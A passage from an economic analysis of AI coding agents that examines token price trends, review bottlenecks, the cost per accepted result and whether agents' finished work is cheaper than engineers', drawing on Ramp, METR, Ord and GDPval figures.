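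This calculation favors AI-only production because it assumes that automatic checks can find the good part at no cost, that nothing harmful gets through, and that somebody wants all the extra software. The app-store figures give reason to doubt the last assumption. An online shop with one working password page, for example, has no use for 99 more.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument for removing people. They show that giving an agent a step that a person does better can save time, because handing work back to the person also takes time. Suppose an engineer can write a plan in 15 minutes. An agent's plan is right 80% of the time and takes 20 minutes to check. If the agent retries after each failure, checking takes 20/0.8 = 25 minutes on average, so the engineer should write the plan.

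Now add a second step, in which the agent writes the code. It gets this right 90% of the time, and checking again takes 20 minutes per attempt. If the engineer writes the plan and checks the code, the average total is 15 + 20/0.9, or about 37 minutes. If the agent does both steps and the engineer checks only the final code, both are right 72% of the time, and the average is 20/0.72, or about 28 minutes. The agent should therefore write the plan too, even though the engineer is better at it. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the agent's time is free and that the final check catches every mistake.)

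In this theory a person still checks the end of each chain, so it supports fewer human checks rather than none. It also implies that change can be sudden, because small improvements in AI may make little difference until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the firm reorganises several steps at once. Slow growth in releases today is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

The disagreement is about whether AI can do the remaining stages well enough. If agents can't judge whether a change suits the product, the software still needs a human reviewer, and the engineer's time keeps rising in value. If they can, the reviewer mostly delays the work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's expectations to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

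### What mixed teams can't tell us

Data from human-AI teams can't show what happens when AI works alone, because people were still involved in the later stages. Demirer and colleagues estimated only how much output rises when there is more code and human effort stays the same.

Their formula gives the wrong answer for that case. With an elasticity below 1, output falls to zero as H falls to zero, however much code there is, yet StrongDM's factory produces software. People still work there, but on specifications and scenarios, which aren't among the stages in the model.

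The model also assumes much of the answer. When an agent does part of a stage, its work counts only up to the amount that a person has reviewed:

useful AI output = min(a, φ·h),

where a is what the agent produces, h is the time spent on review, and φ is how much work an hour of review can cover. Unreviewed work is worth nothing unless φ is infinite, which Demirer and colleagues define as full automation. People who expect AI-only production to win are in effect predicting that φ will become very large for most software. Nothing in the GitHub data measures how close it is, because a reviewer who catches a serious fault every day and one who approves everything a day late can leave the same queue behind them.

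## How fast are token prices falling?

Token prices matter more to a process without reviewers than to a team whose work waits for a reviewer. How fast they are falling depends on which of three prices you measure. The list price is what a provider advertises per million tokens. The effective price is what customers pay on average across the models they use. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a test.

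The three prices have moved very differently. The quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year in 2024 and 2025. The effective price about halved between March and October 2026, but OpenAI's list price for its best model was at least four times as high in November 2026 as in August 2025.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

To estimate quality-adjusted prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price of those tokens, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting the tokens is important because a reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more per answer. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would ignore the others, and fitted

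ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years and logit(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The cost of reaching a given score then falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂).

| Test | Yearly fall (factor) | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
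| Faults in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 13 |

The software estimate is the weakest of the three. Its 13 data points don't rule out a price increase, which a factor below 1 would mean. How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for scores in the lowest range.

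Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices were falling much faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the test and the score. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 did better on the same kind of science questions for $0.12. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower because they priced whole tests instead of single tokens, left out the technology's earliest years, and had nearly ten times as many models per test.

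Their data stop in November 2025, but buyers have continued to get more for their money. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, though their list prices were two and a half times that of Opus 5.5.

### List prices

The table compares models from August to October 2025 with their counterparts in autumn 2026. The older prices come from the technology company Everpure and from Anthropic. The newer ones come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and from Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026). Each pair of figures gives the prices per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The last column assumes three input tokens for every output token, a common convention.

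| Kind of model | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's most capable | GPT-5: $1.25/$10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8/$40 | +365% |
| Anthropic's most expensive | Opus 4.1: $15/$75 | Fable 5.2: $8/$40 | −47% |
| Anthropic's mid-priced | Sonnet 4.5: $3/$15 | Sonnet 5.5: $2/$10 | −33% |
| Anthropic's small | Haiku 4.5: $1/$5 | Haiku 5.5: $0.10/$0.50 | −90% |

Whether flagship prices rose therefore depends on the company and, for Anthropic, on the month used for comparison. In late 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at $5/$25, which the data company YipitData notes was 67% below the price of Opus 4.1. Fable 5.2 costs 60% more than Opus 4.5.

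OpenAI's increase partly reflects how it labels its models. The company now sells Astra for the hardest projects and a cheaper model, Sol, for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2/$10, about 16% more than GPT-5 did, so customers content with the second-best model have seen little change. The big increase applies to a more expensive class of model that OpenAI added, and the price of that class has started to fall. GPT-6 Astra cost $10/$50 in September, according to OpenAI.

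Prices have fallen furthest for the cheapest models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1/$6 in June 2026 and cut the price to $0.20/$1.20 at the end of July. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10/$0.50. Anthropic's most expensive model now costs 80 times as much as Haiku, up from 15 times a year ago.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar divide in 62 list prices for input tokens from 2020 to 2026. Prices of economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million tokens, halved every 1.10 years, a fall of 47% a year. Prices of mid-tier models, at $0.50 to $5, halved every 1.55 years, or 36% a year. The estimated halving time for flagship models, above $5, was 3.59 years, but that number means very little because the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation in their prices.

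The other two curves don't fit well either, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation. Du also defines the tiers by price, so a model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier instead of pulling its average down. This probably makes the falls look slower than they were. The half-life for economy models was also a poor guide to later prices. It implies a fall of about 15% in three months, but Luna's input price fell by 90% between June and the autumn.

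The cost of using a model can also rise while its list price stays the same. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came with a new tokenizer, and when Willison ran a 4,279-line Python file through it, he got 27% more tokens than with Sonnet 4.6, so reading that file would cost 27% more at the same price per token.

### What customers pay

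Ramp, which provides businesses with cards and software for managing their spending, tracks the effective price of tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that this price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. For OpenAI and Anthropic models together, Ramp (2026) gives $0.76 for the week ending September 25 and $0.56 for the week ending October 23.

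Prices did not fall steadily. OpenAI's effective price rose from $0.48 in early September to $0.80 later that month, perhaps because customers were trying out the new and expensive GPT-6 Astra, then fell to $0.46 in October. Measuring from the March peak also makes the decline look larger. Ramp separately reports an average of $0.72 for April, so if the two series are comparable, most of the fall to September happened within weeks of the peak. The figures come from firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking token spending, and Ramp doesn't consider them representative of all the AI spending it sees.

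An average like this can fall even if no model gets cheaper. In April, Ramp's customers paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose a firm uses 80 million tokens of Opus and 20 million of Haiku in a month. It pays $80 + $8 = $88 for 100 million tokens, an average of $0.88 per million. Here are two ways its average could drop to $0.64 the next month, with both prices unchanged.

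| | Opus tokens | Haiku tokens | Bill | Average per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 million | 20 million | $88 | $0.88 |
| The firm moves half its Opus work to Haiku | 40 million | 60 million | $64 | $0.64 |
| The firm keeps its Opus work and adds simple jobs | 80 million | 120 million | $128 | $0.64 |

The average falls by 27% in both cases, but the firm saves money in only one of them, by settling for a weaker model. In the other, it has cut nothing and is paying 45% more.

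Ramp's customers shifted towards cheaper models, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% at its August peak to 45% in September. But at Ramp's April prices, a shift of that size from Opus 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lower the average price by only about 4%, and one from GPT-5.5 to Haiku by about 9%. From August 1 to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). So price cuts, cheaper rereading of stored text, or moves between models within each group probably mattered more than the shift away from frontier models.

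Effective prices are far below list prices mainly because of caching. Providers can store text that a model has already processed and charge much less when the model reads it again. This saves agents a lot of money, because much of what they process is text they have already read.

On the day Claude Fable 5 came out, Willison used 58.7 million tokens at a total cost of about $83, or $1.41 per million. Cache reads made up 98% of the tokens and cost $1 per million. The rest cost $10 per million for new input, $12.50 for writing text to the cache and $50 for output. With Fable 5.2, the same tokens would cost about $32, or $0.54 per million, if writing to the cache still costs 1.25 times the input price. The total would be 62% lower, although advertised prices fell by only 20%, because Anthropic cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.20 per million.

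Estimates of token prices depend heavily on the method. Another index, The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026), was $5.11 per million tokens on October 22, nine times Ramp's figure for the same week. It covers OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies. The Grid uses list prices without cache discounts and weights each model by the money spent on it, which gives expensive models more influence. Dividing The Grid's total daily spending, $32.0 million, by its 28.1 trillion tokens gives $1.14 per million.

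### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in quality-adjusted prices into three parts: better hardware, better algorithms and shrinking profit margins. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so they assume that competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Its price should then fall only when hardware or algorithms improve. They estimate the hardware part from separate data on chips, then attribute the rest of the open-weight fall to algorithms and any extra fall among closed models to shrinking margins. The table applies this method to their published figures for all models and for open-weight ones. The three parts multiply to give the total.

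| Part of the yearly fall | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, uses a hardware factor of about 1.3, which would raise the algorithmic part for the science questions to about 3.5. "Algorithms" here covers every technical improvement other than chips. Much of that is getting the same skill out of less computation. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, or build models that use only part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Du calculates that this cuts computation 18-fold.

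AI now does some of this optimisation too. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code that runs its models, and reported that this and related improvements cut the cost of serving them by 20%. On the day Willison reported this, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. If 20% was the whole saving, Luna can cover its serving cost at the new price only if that cost was at most a quarter of the old price, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Either OpenAI had been charging at least four times what Luna cost to serve, or it began selling at a loss. (Other savings may have helped, in which case the old markup could have been smaller.)

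Either way, OpenAI had a competitive reason to cut the price. The cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison promptly moved one of his sites from Google's model to Luna. The big companies now copy each other's prices. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember both cost $0.10/$0.50 for shorter prompts, the same as GPT-6 Luna. In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8/$40, and OpenAI chose the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

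Chinese and open-weight models may also hold prices down, because customers could switch to them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, slightly above GPT-6 Astra, for a fifth of the price. Few American firms have switched, though. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source models, and Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower, because its count includes every customer of services like OpenRouter, which also sell closed models. Still, OpenAI is evidently watching these models' prices. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out in September that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

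Competition can lower prices only until the profit margin is gone. After that, any further fall would have to come from improvements in hardware and algorithms. On the science questions, these together lower prices by a factor of 4.6 a year, so losing the effect of competition would make little difference. On mathematics, prices would fall by a factor of 4.7 a year instead of 11.7.

### What could stop the fall

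Computing capacity could limit how fast prices fall. Token use among Ramp's customers grew 37% between late September and late October. One month is too short to extrapolate from, but suppose demand grew tenfold in a year. With hardware and algorithms improving 4.6-fold a year, providers would still have to spend about twice as much on computing to keep up. If they couldn't get enough chips or electricity, they would have to raise prices or ration use.

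So far, AI companies have both raised prices and restricted access. Everpure links the 2026 rise in flagship prices to scarce computing. GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its individual Copilot plans in April because agents were using far more computing than it had designed the plans for. Anthropic was unsure of its capacity and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by the token. It dropped that plan in July, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol with no such restriction, which suggests that scarcity raises prices less easily when a rival has spare capacity.

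Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at $2/$10 and announced that both would double to $4/$20 on December 1. An introductory offer isn't by itself a sign of scarcity, but the increase may show whether customers stay when cheaper models of similar quality are available.

A company with a clearly better model could also keep its price high. Du found that reasoning models cost 83 times as much as other models in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had almost no competition at $15 per million input tokens. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, not cost, because otherwise nobody could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit, which Du doesn't show. Even so, the premium collapsed within months of R1's release.

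Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, saw the same thing happening to Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic was charging nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI, and he told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but "that edge is wearing down". The October figures make this less certain. OpenAI's effective price fell 42% in four weeks and Anthropic's only 16%, yet Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51% to 61%. Many customers were evidently willing to pay a third more per token for models they preferred.

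### Are prices below cost?

Whether token prices have to rise once investors stop covering laboratories' losses depends on which costs those prices don't cover. Suppose a laboratory charges $1.50 per million tokens, spends $1.00 on serving them, and has spent $2 billion on training the model. It earns $0.50 on each million, so it has to sell 4,000 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If it sells only half of that before a better model comes along, it loses $1 billion, but it could become profitable without raising its price by spending less on training or selling more tokens. A laboratory that charged less than $1.00 would lose more money with every sale and would eventually have to raise its price.

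The strongest evidence that tokens are subsidized comes from subscriptions. In June 2026, Willison was paying OpenAI and Anthropic $100 a month each, and using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each at list prices. Larger companies could no longer buy such plans. When GitHub began charging Copilot users by usage, the change "shocked users who were suddenly confronted with the true cost", according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). But even a 90% discount doesn't prove that the seller is losing money if the list price includes a large markup. Light users' subscriptions also help pay for heavy users' tokens.

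Prices per token are harder to judge because providers may be subsidising them. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, says the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders cover the difference. It mentions that xAI's part of its parent company loses over $6 billion a year, but a loss like that can include training and new data centres, so it doesn't show what a token costs to serve. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026), the investor Tunguz took the rise in OpenAI's flagship prices as a sign that the company had been subsidising them. OpenAI may equally have raised them because its newer models were larger, or because customers would pay.

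Two facts suggest that most prices per token cover serving costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both take 50% off for requests that can wait, which would be odd if they already lost money at full price. Open-weight models, which many competing companies host, have also become cheaper almost as fast as closed ones on the science questions. Those hosts didn't pay to train the models and have less reason to sell at a loss for years. The cheapest models of late 2026 are the most likely exception, because their prices fell so suddenly.

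If token prices had to double, but quality-adjusted prices kept falling by a factor of 5.3 a year, they would return to their old level in about five months (ln 2 / ln 5.3 ≈ 0.42 years). A firm whose agents can do their job with last year's quality would barely notice the increase. A firm that always needs the newest flagship model couldn't count on prices falling back, because flagship prices have shown no steady decline.

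## Is an agent's finished work cheaper than a person's?

A price per token doesn't say what a finished change costs, because agents differ greatly in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. A firm's spending on tokens is

bill = jobs × tokens per job × price per token.

The effective price per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. If each job then used three times as many tokens, it would cost 77% more than before.

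### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model has no memory of its own between one step of a job and the next. At every step the agent therefore sends it the whole record of the job so far. Suppose the record starts at 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over *n* steps the model reads

20,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

That is 2.4 million tokens for a job of 40 steps and 7.9 million for a job of 80, so doubling the steps more than triples the reading. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, the reading would cost $19 for the short job and $63 for the long one. Caching lowers these costs to about $1.40 and $3.30, if storing new text costs 1.25 times the input price.

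Testing and retrying add steps, and every error message and new attempt goes into the record. A software factory also pays for reviewing agents and simulated users, each with its own record.

People have also started giving agents bigger jobs, and more of them at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026. The study estimated how long requests would take an experienced person, and the share of individual users who made at least one request of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The median researcher at OpenAI generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

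Bills can rise while token prices fall if customers use more tokens. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21%, yet their spending rose 2.1% on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% on Anthropic's. They must have used over a quarter more tokens.

### Bills the size of a salary

A few firms now spend thousands of dollars a month on AI for each employee. Among the 1% of firms on Ramp that spend the most per employee, the median was about $7,200 in August 2026, according to Ramp, and $10,200 in October, according to Kharazian. The August figure was probably low because many engineers were on holiday, and the top 1% is a small group whose spending fluctuates. The median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October. At that rate it would spend $196 a year, which is consistent with an Atlanta Fed survey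 (2026) in which more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* noted that the top firms' AI spending, then $7,449 per employee a month, was less than half of an engineer's typical salary, and that very few firms, if any, spent as much on AI as on an engineer. But those figures average over all employees, including people who hardly use AI. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If that share holds at a top firm where half the staff are engineers, spending $10,200 per employee a month works out to about $14,700 per engineer, which is close to the salary that Ramp's comparison implies.

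AI companies use even more. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, according to Fortune (2026). That growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its researchers have less reason to economise than a customer does.

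Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that Uber used up its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months. By itself, this shows only that Uber spent three times as fast as it had planned. More worryingly, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to connect the rising spending on Claude with anything customers valued, such as more useful features.

The consultancy Gartner forecasts that coding agents will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. The top firms' spending makes this plausible for heavy users, but it looks very far off for the median firm, which spends $16.32 a month.

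Even if Gartner turns out to be right, agents' work isn't necessarily expensive, because a salary and a token bill may buy very different amounts of work. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and finishes one feature. Adding $10,000 of tokens brings the total to $25,000. If the engineer now finishes two features, each costs $12,500, which is less than before. If the engineer finishes only one and a half, the cost rises to about $16,700 per feature. The break-even point is about 1.67 features. Macdonald complains that he can't count the features he gets for the $25,000.

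Most of this spending also comes on top of wages. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use drops at the weekend, as the rest of their card spending does. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for 14.3% of the week's tokens. Its share was 9.8% in late 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, so employees probably start and supervise most of the work. A few software factories could still be running every night without noticeably changing the total, and a factory might be idle on Sunday because nobody wrote a specification on Saturday.

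### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

To compare the cost of an agent with that of a person, we need to look at the same piece of work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

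METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially, but so had the size of the models and the number of tokens they used on each task. Ord reasoned that if costs were growing faster than horizons, the newest agents would be getting less competitive with people, even as they managed longer tasks. He compares the result to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

His evidence is a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. For each model, a curve shows how the time horizon grows as METR allows the agent to spend more on each task. The curves rise steeply, then flatten. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, and its lowest rate is $120 an hour.

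Ord marked two points on each model's curve of time horizon against budget. The sweet spot is where the hourly cost, *C*/*h*(*C*), is lowest, with *C* the budget per task and *h*(*C*) the time horizon it buys. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before the sweet spot and by less than 1% after it. The saturation point is where the curve is so flat that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the 10% is somewhat arbitrary, but METR's published horizons come from near this end of the curve, because METR wants to know the best a model can do.

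| Model | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At its full horizon, o3 appeared to cost nearly three times as much as an engineer, and it would still fail half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical use of agents would fall further behind METR's trend.

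Ord acknowledged the weak points in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and he didn't plot costs against release dates or fit a trend. Some curves rose at the end because certain models didn't submit an answer until the last moment. Most importantly, METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of o1, an older and very expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower, and he warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. Without o3 and GPT-5, little of the upward trend remains.

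### The reply from the cost of individual tasks

Ord's critics point out that an agent's bill can rise because it is doing longer tasks or because it is spending more for each hour the work would take a person. If an agent cost $2 last year for a task that takes a person one hour, and costs $16 now for one that takes eight, the bill has grown eightfold but the hourly cost hasn't changed.

METR's public data on individual runs can be used to tell the two apart. For each task that an agent completed, the cost ratio is the inference cost, estimated from the number of tokens, divided by what a person would have been paid. For tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, the median ratio for recent frontier models is about 3%, and it hasn't risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a person, 3% is $3.60 per hour of human work.

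A second test caps agents' spending at a fraction of human pay. If progress depended on using ever more tokens, it should slow under a tight cap. The test measures the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap. This length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or one set anywhere from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost. A tight cap rules out some models, but enough others stay under it to continue the trend.

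The two methods can give such different answers for the same model because Ord divides the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. For its curve, METR counts every run that hasn't finished within the budget as a failure and estimates the horizon from tasks of all lengths. Successes on four-hour tasks therefore raise an agent's estimated horizon, even if that horizon is under two hours.

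Suppose, for example, that an agent spends $2 on a typical 1.6-hour task and $10 on each four-hour task it completes. With a budget of $2, all the four-hour tasks count as failures and the horizon is one hour. With a budget of $10, some of them succeed and the horizon rises to 1.6 hours. Ord's method then gives $10/1.6 = $6.25 an hour, but the agent never worked at that rate. It spent $1.25 an hour on the 1.6-hour tasks and $2.50 an hour on the four-hour ones.

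In the real data, GPT-5's median cost on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, while Ord's method puts the budget needed to reach a horizon in that range at more than $10. The method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a trend where there isn't one.

The critics are right on the main point, that recent agents could do tasks near their horizon for a small fraction of an engineer's pay. But Ord's curves still show that extending the same model's horizon soon gets very expensive. A firm whose agent can't do a job is unlikely to fix that by spending ten times as much.

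### What the failures cost

The 3% figure also has a weakness: it comes mainly from successful attempts. At any given task length, agents are more likely to complete the tasks that are easy and cheap. In METR's data, the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, probably because only the cheapest long tasks end in success. Including failed attempts raises the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failures were also expensive, but makes little difference for most other models.

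Failed tasks can cost more than successful ones. In Microsoft Research's TokenEconomizer study, the 17% of tasks that failed took 32% of the spending, so a failed task cost about 2.3 times as much as a successful one on average. Including the spending on failures raises the average cost per successful task by 47%.

We can roughly adjust the cost ratio for failed attempts. At its 50% horizon, an agent fails once for every success. If a successful attempt costs 3% of human pay and a failed one costs 2.3 times as much, each success costs 3% + 6.9%, or about 10% of human pay, once the failure is included. That is about three times the original figure but still cheap, so failed attempts alone don't restore Ord's conclusion.

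A benchmark leaves out the more expensive step of checking which attempts succeeded. METR scores its tasks automatically, but in a firm somebody usually has to check the work.

### The cost of an accepted result

The figure that a buyer needs is the cost per accepted result, which is all the spending on attempts and checks divided by the number of results good enough to use. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then getting one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average and

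cost per accepted result = (*a* + *k*)/*p*.

Suppose an agent's attempt costs $6 in tokens, a person's check costs $25, and half of the attempts are good enough. Each accepted result then costs an average of ($6 + $25)/0.5 = $62, about ten times the token cost of one attempt.

| What changes | Calculation | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6 + 25)/0.5 | $62.00 |
| Tokens become ten times cheaper | (0.60 + 25)/0.5 | $51.20 |
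| Tokens become free | (0 + 25)/0.5 | $50.00 |
| 80% of attempts succeed | (6 + 25)/0.8 | $38.75 |
| The check takes half as long | (6 + 12.50)/0.5 | $37.00 |

A tenfold fall in token prices saves about $11, and making tokens free would save only another $1.20. The firm would gain twice as much from an agent that succeeds more often, or from tests and summaries that let the engineer check faster. It could get some of that by spending more on tokens, for example by having the agent test its work more thoroughly before anyone looks at it. (Whether to remove the person's check altogether is a separate choice, and cheaper tokens matter much more to it.)

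Whether $62 is cheap depends on how long the task would take an engineer. At $120 an hour, it saves almost half on an hour of work, but it is more than the $40 an engineer would cost for a 20-minute task.

More generally, let *r* be the cost of an attempt and *c* the cost of a check, both as shares of what a person would be paid for the whole task. The agent is cheaper when (*r* + *c*)/*p* is less than 1, or

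*p* > *r* + *c*.

If an agent's attempt costs 3% as much as a person doing the task, and checking it costs 20% as much, the agent has to succeed more than 23% of the time to be cheaper. Free tokens would lower that threshold to 20%.

This also limits how long a task can be before a person is cheaper. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work, it succeeds on half of tasks whose length equals its horizon, a quarter of tasks twice that long, and so on. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to 4.2 hours. Free tokens would raise that limit to 4.6 hours, while doubling the horizon would raise it to 8.5.

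All of these sums assume that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often wrong. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The success rate is still 50%, but retrying achieves nothing. If the agent attempts each task once for $31 and a person does the failed ones for $120 each, the average task costs $31 + $60 = $91. If the agent makes up to three attempts, the tasks it can't do cost $93 + $120 = $213 each. The average is then $122, slightly more than the $120 it would cost to give every task to a person.

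### Savings after review and rework

In 2025 OpenAI made this kind of calculation with measured costs. Its GDPval test covers work from 44 occupations, including software development. Professionals compared AI models' answers with other professionals' work, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's answers at least as good in 39% of comparisons. On average, a task cost $361 for a professional to do, and checking an answer cost $86. The middle column below is calculated from those averages and OpenAI's published ratios.

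| How the work gets done | Cost per task | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| Use GPT-5's answer unchecked | $0.76 | 474 |
| Check one answer, and have a professional do the task if it isn't good enough | $306 | 1.18 |
| Check answers and retry until one is good enough | $221 | 1.63 |

The first row is a naive comparison because it counts every bad answer as finished work. Including review and rework reduces a saving factor of 474 to less than 2. The figure with retries is based on the assumption that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, so the true figure is probably lower.

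OpenAI's calculation assumes that a professional who rejects the model's answer starts again from nothing. This overstates the cost of using the model, since a flawed draft often saves some work. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of a bad answer that gets past the reviewer, which in software could be far more than $361.

Success rates have risen a lot since then. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 71% of comparisons. With the same checking cost, and ignoring the small cost of tokens, the saving factors would be about 1.9 with one attempt and 3.0 with retries. Even for a model that never failed, the saving factor would be at most 4.2 ($361/$86) if someone still spent $86 checking each answer.

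### When more spending stops helping

GDPval measures the cost of finishing a fixed task. Some software work, such as making a program faster, has no fixed end, so the relevant comparison is how much improvement each extra dollar buys. For this, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would make the same progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

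METR compared the cost of human and agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents the record-holding program from March 2026, which trained the model in under 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on runs to improve it.

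The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of them. The human estimate is very uncertain, and METR says its set-up for the agents was probably wasteful. A more efficient set-up would make the early gains cheaper, but METR doesn't expect it to raise the most an agent could achieve.

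An agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, but a firm can't get ten times the improvement by running it ten times. According to METR, this is because agents find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, running it again doesn't help. A newer model may find more kinds, and when an agent can find everything that a person can, the person will no longer be better value at any budget.

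Cheaper tokens would have made little difference to the cost of these runs. The agents had constant access to expensive processors for testing their ideas, and those experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Even if tokens accounted for all the remaining cost, a tenfold cut in their price would have lowered the total for those runs by 9% to 27%.

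## Can cheaper tokens tip the balance from teams to AI alone?

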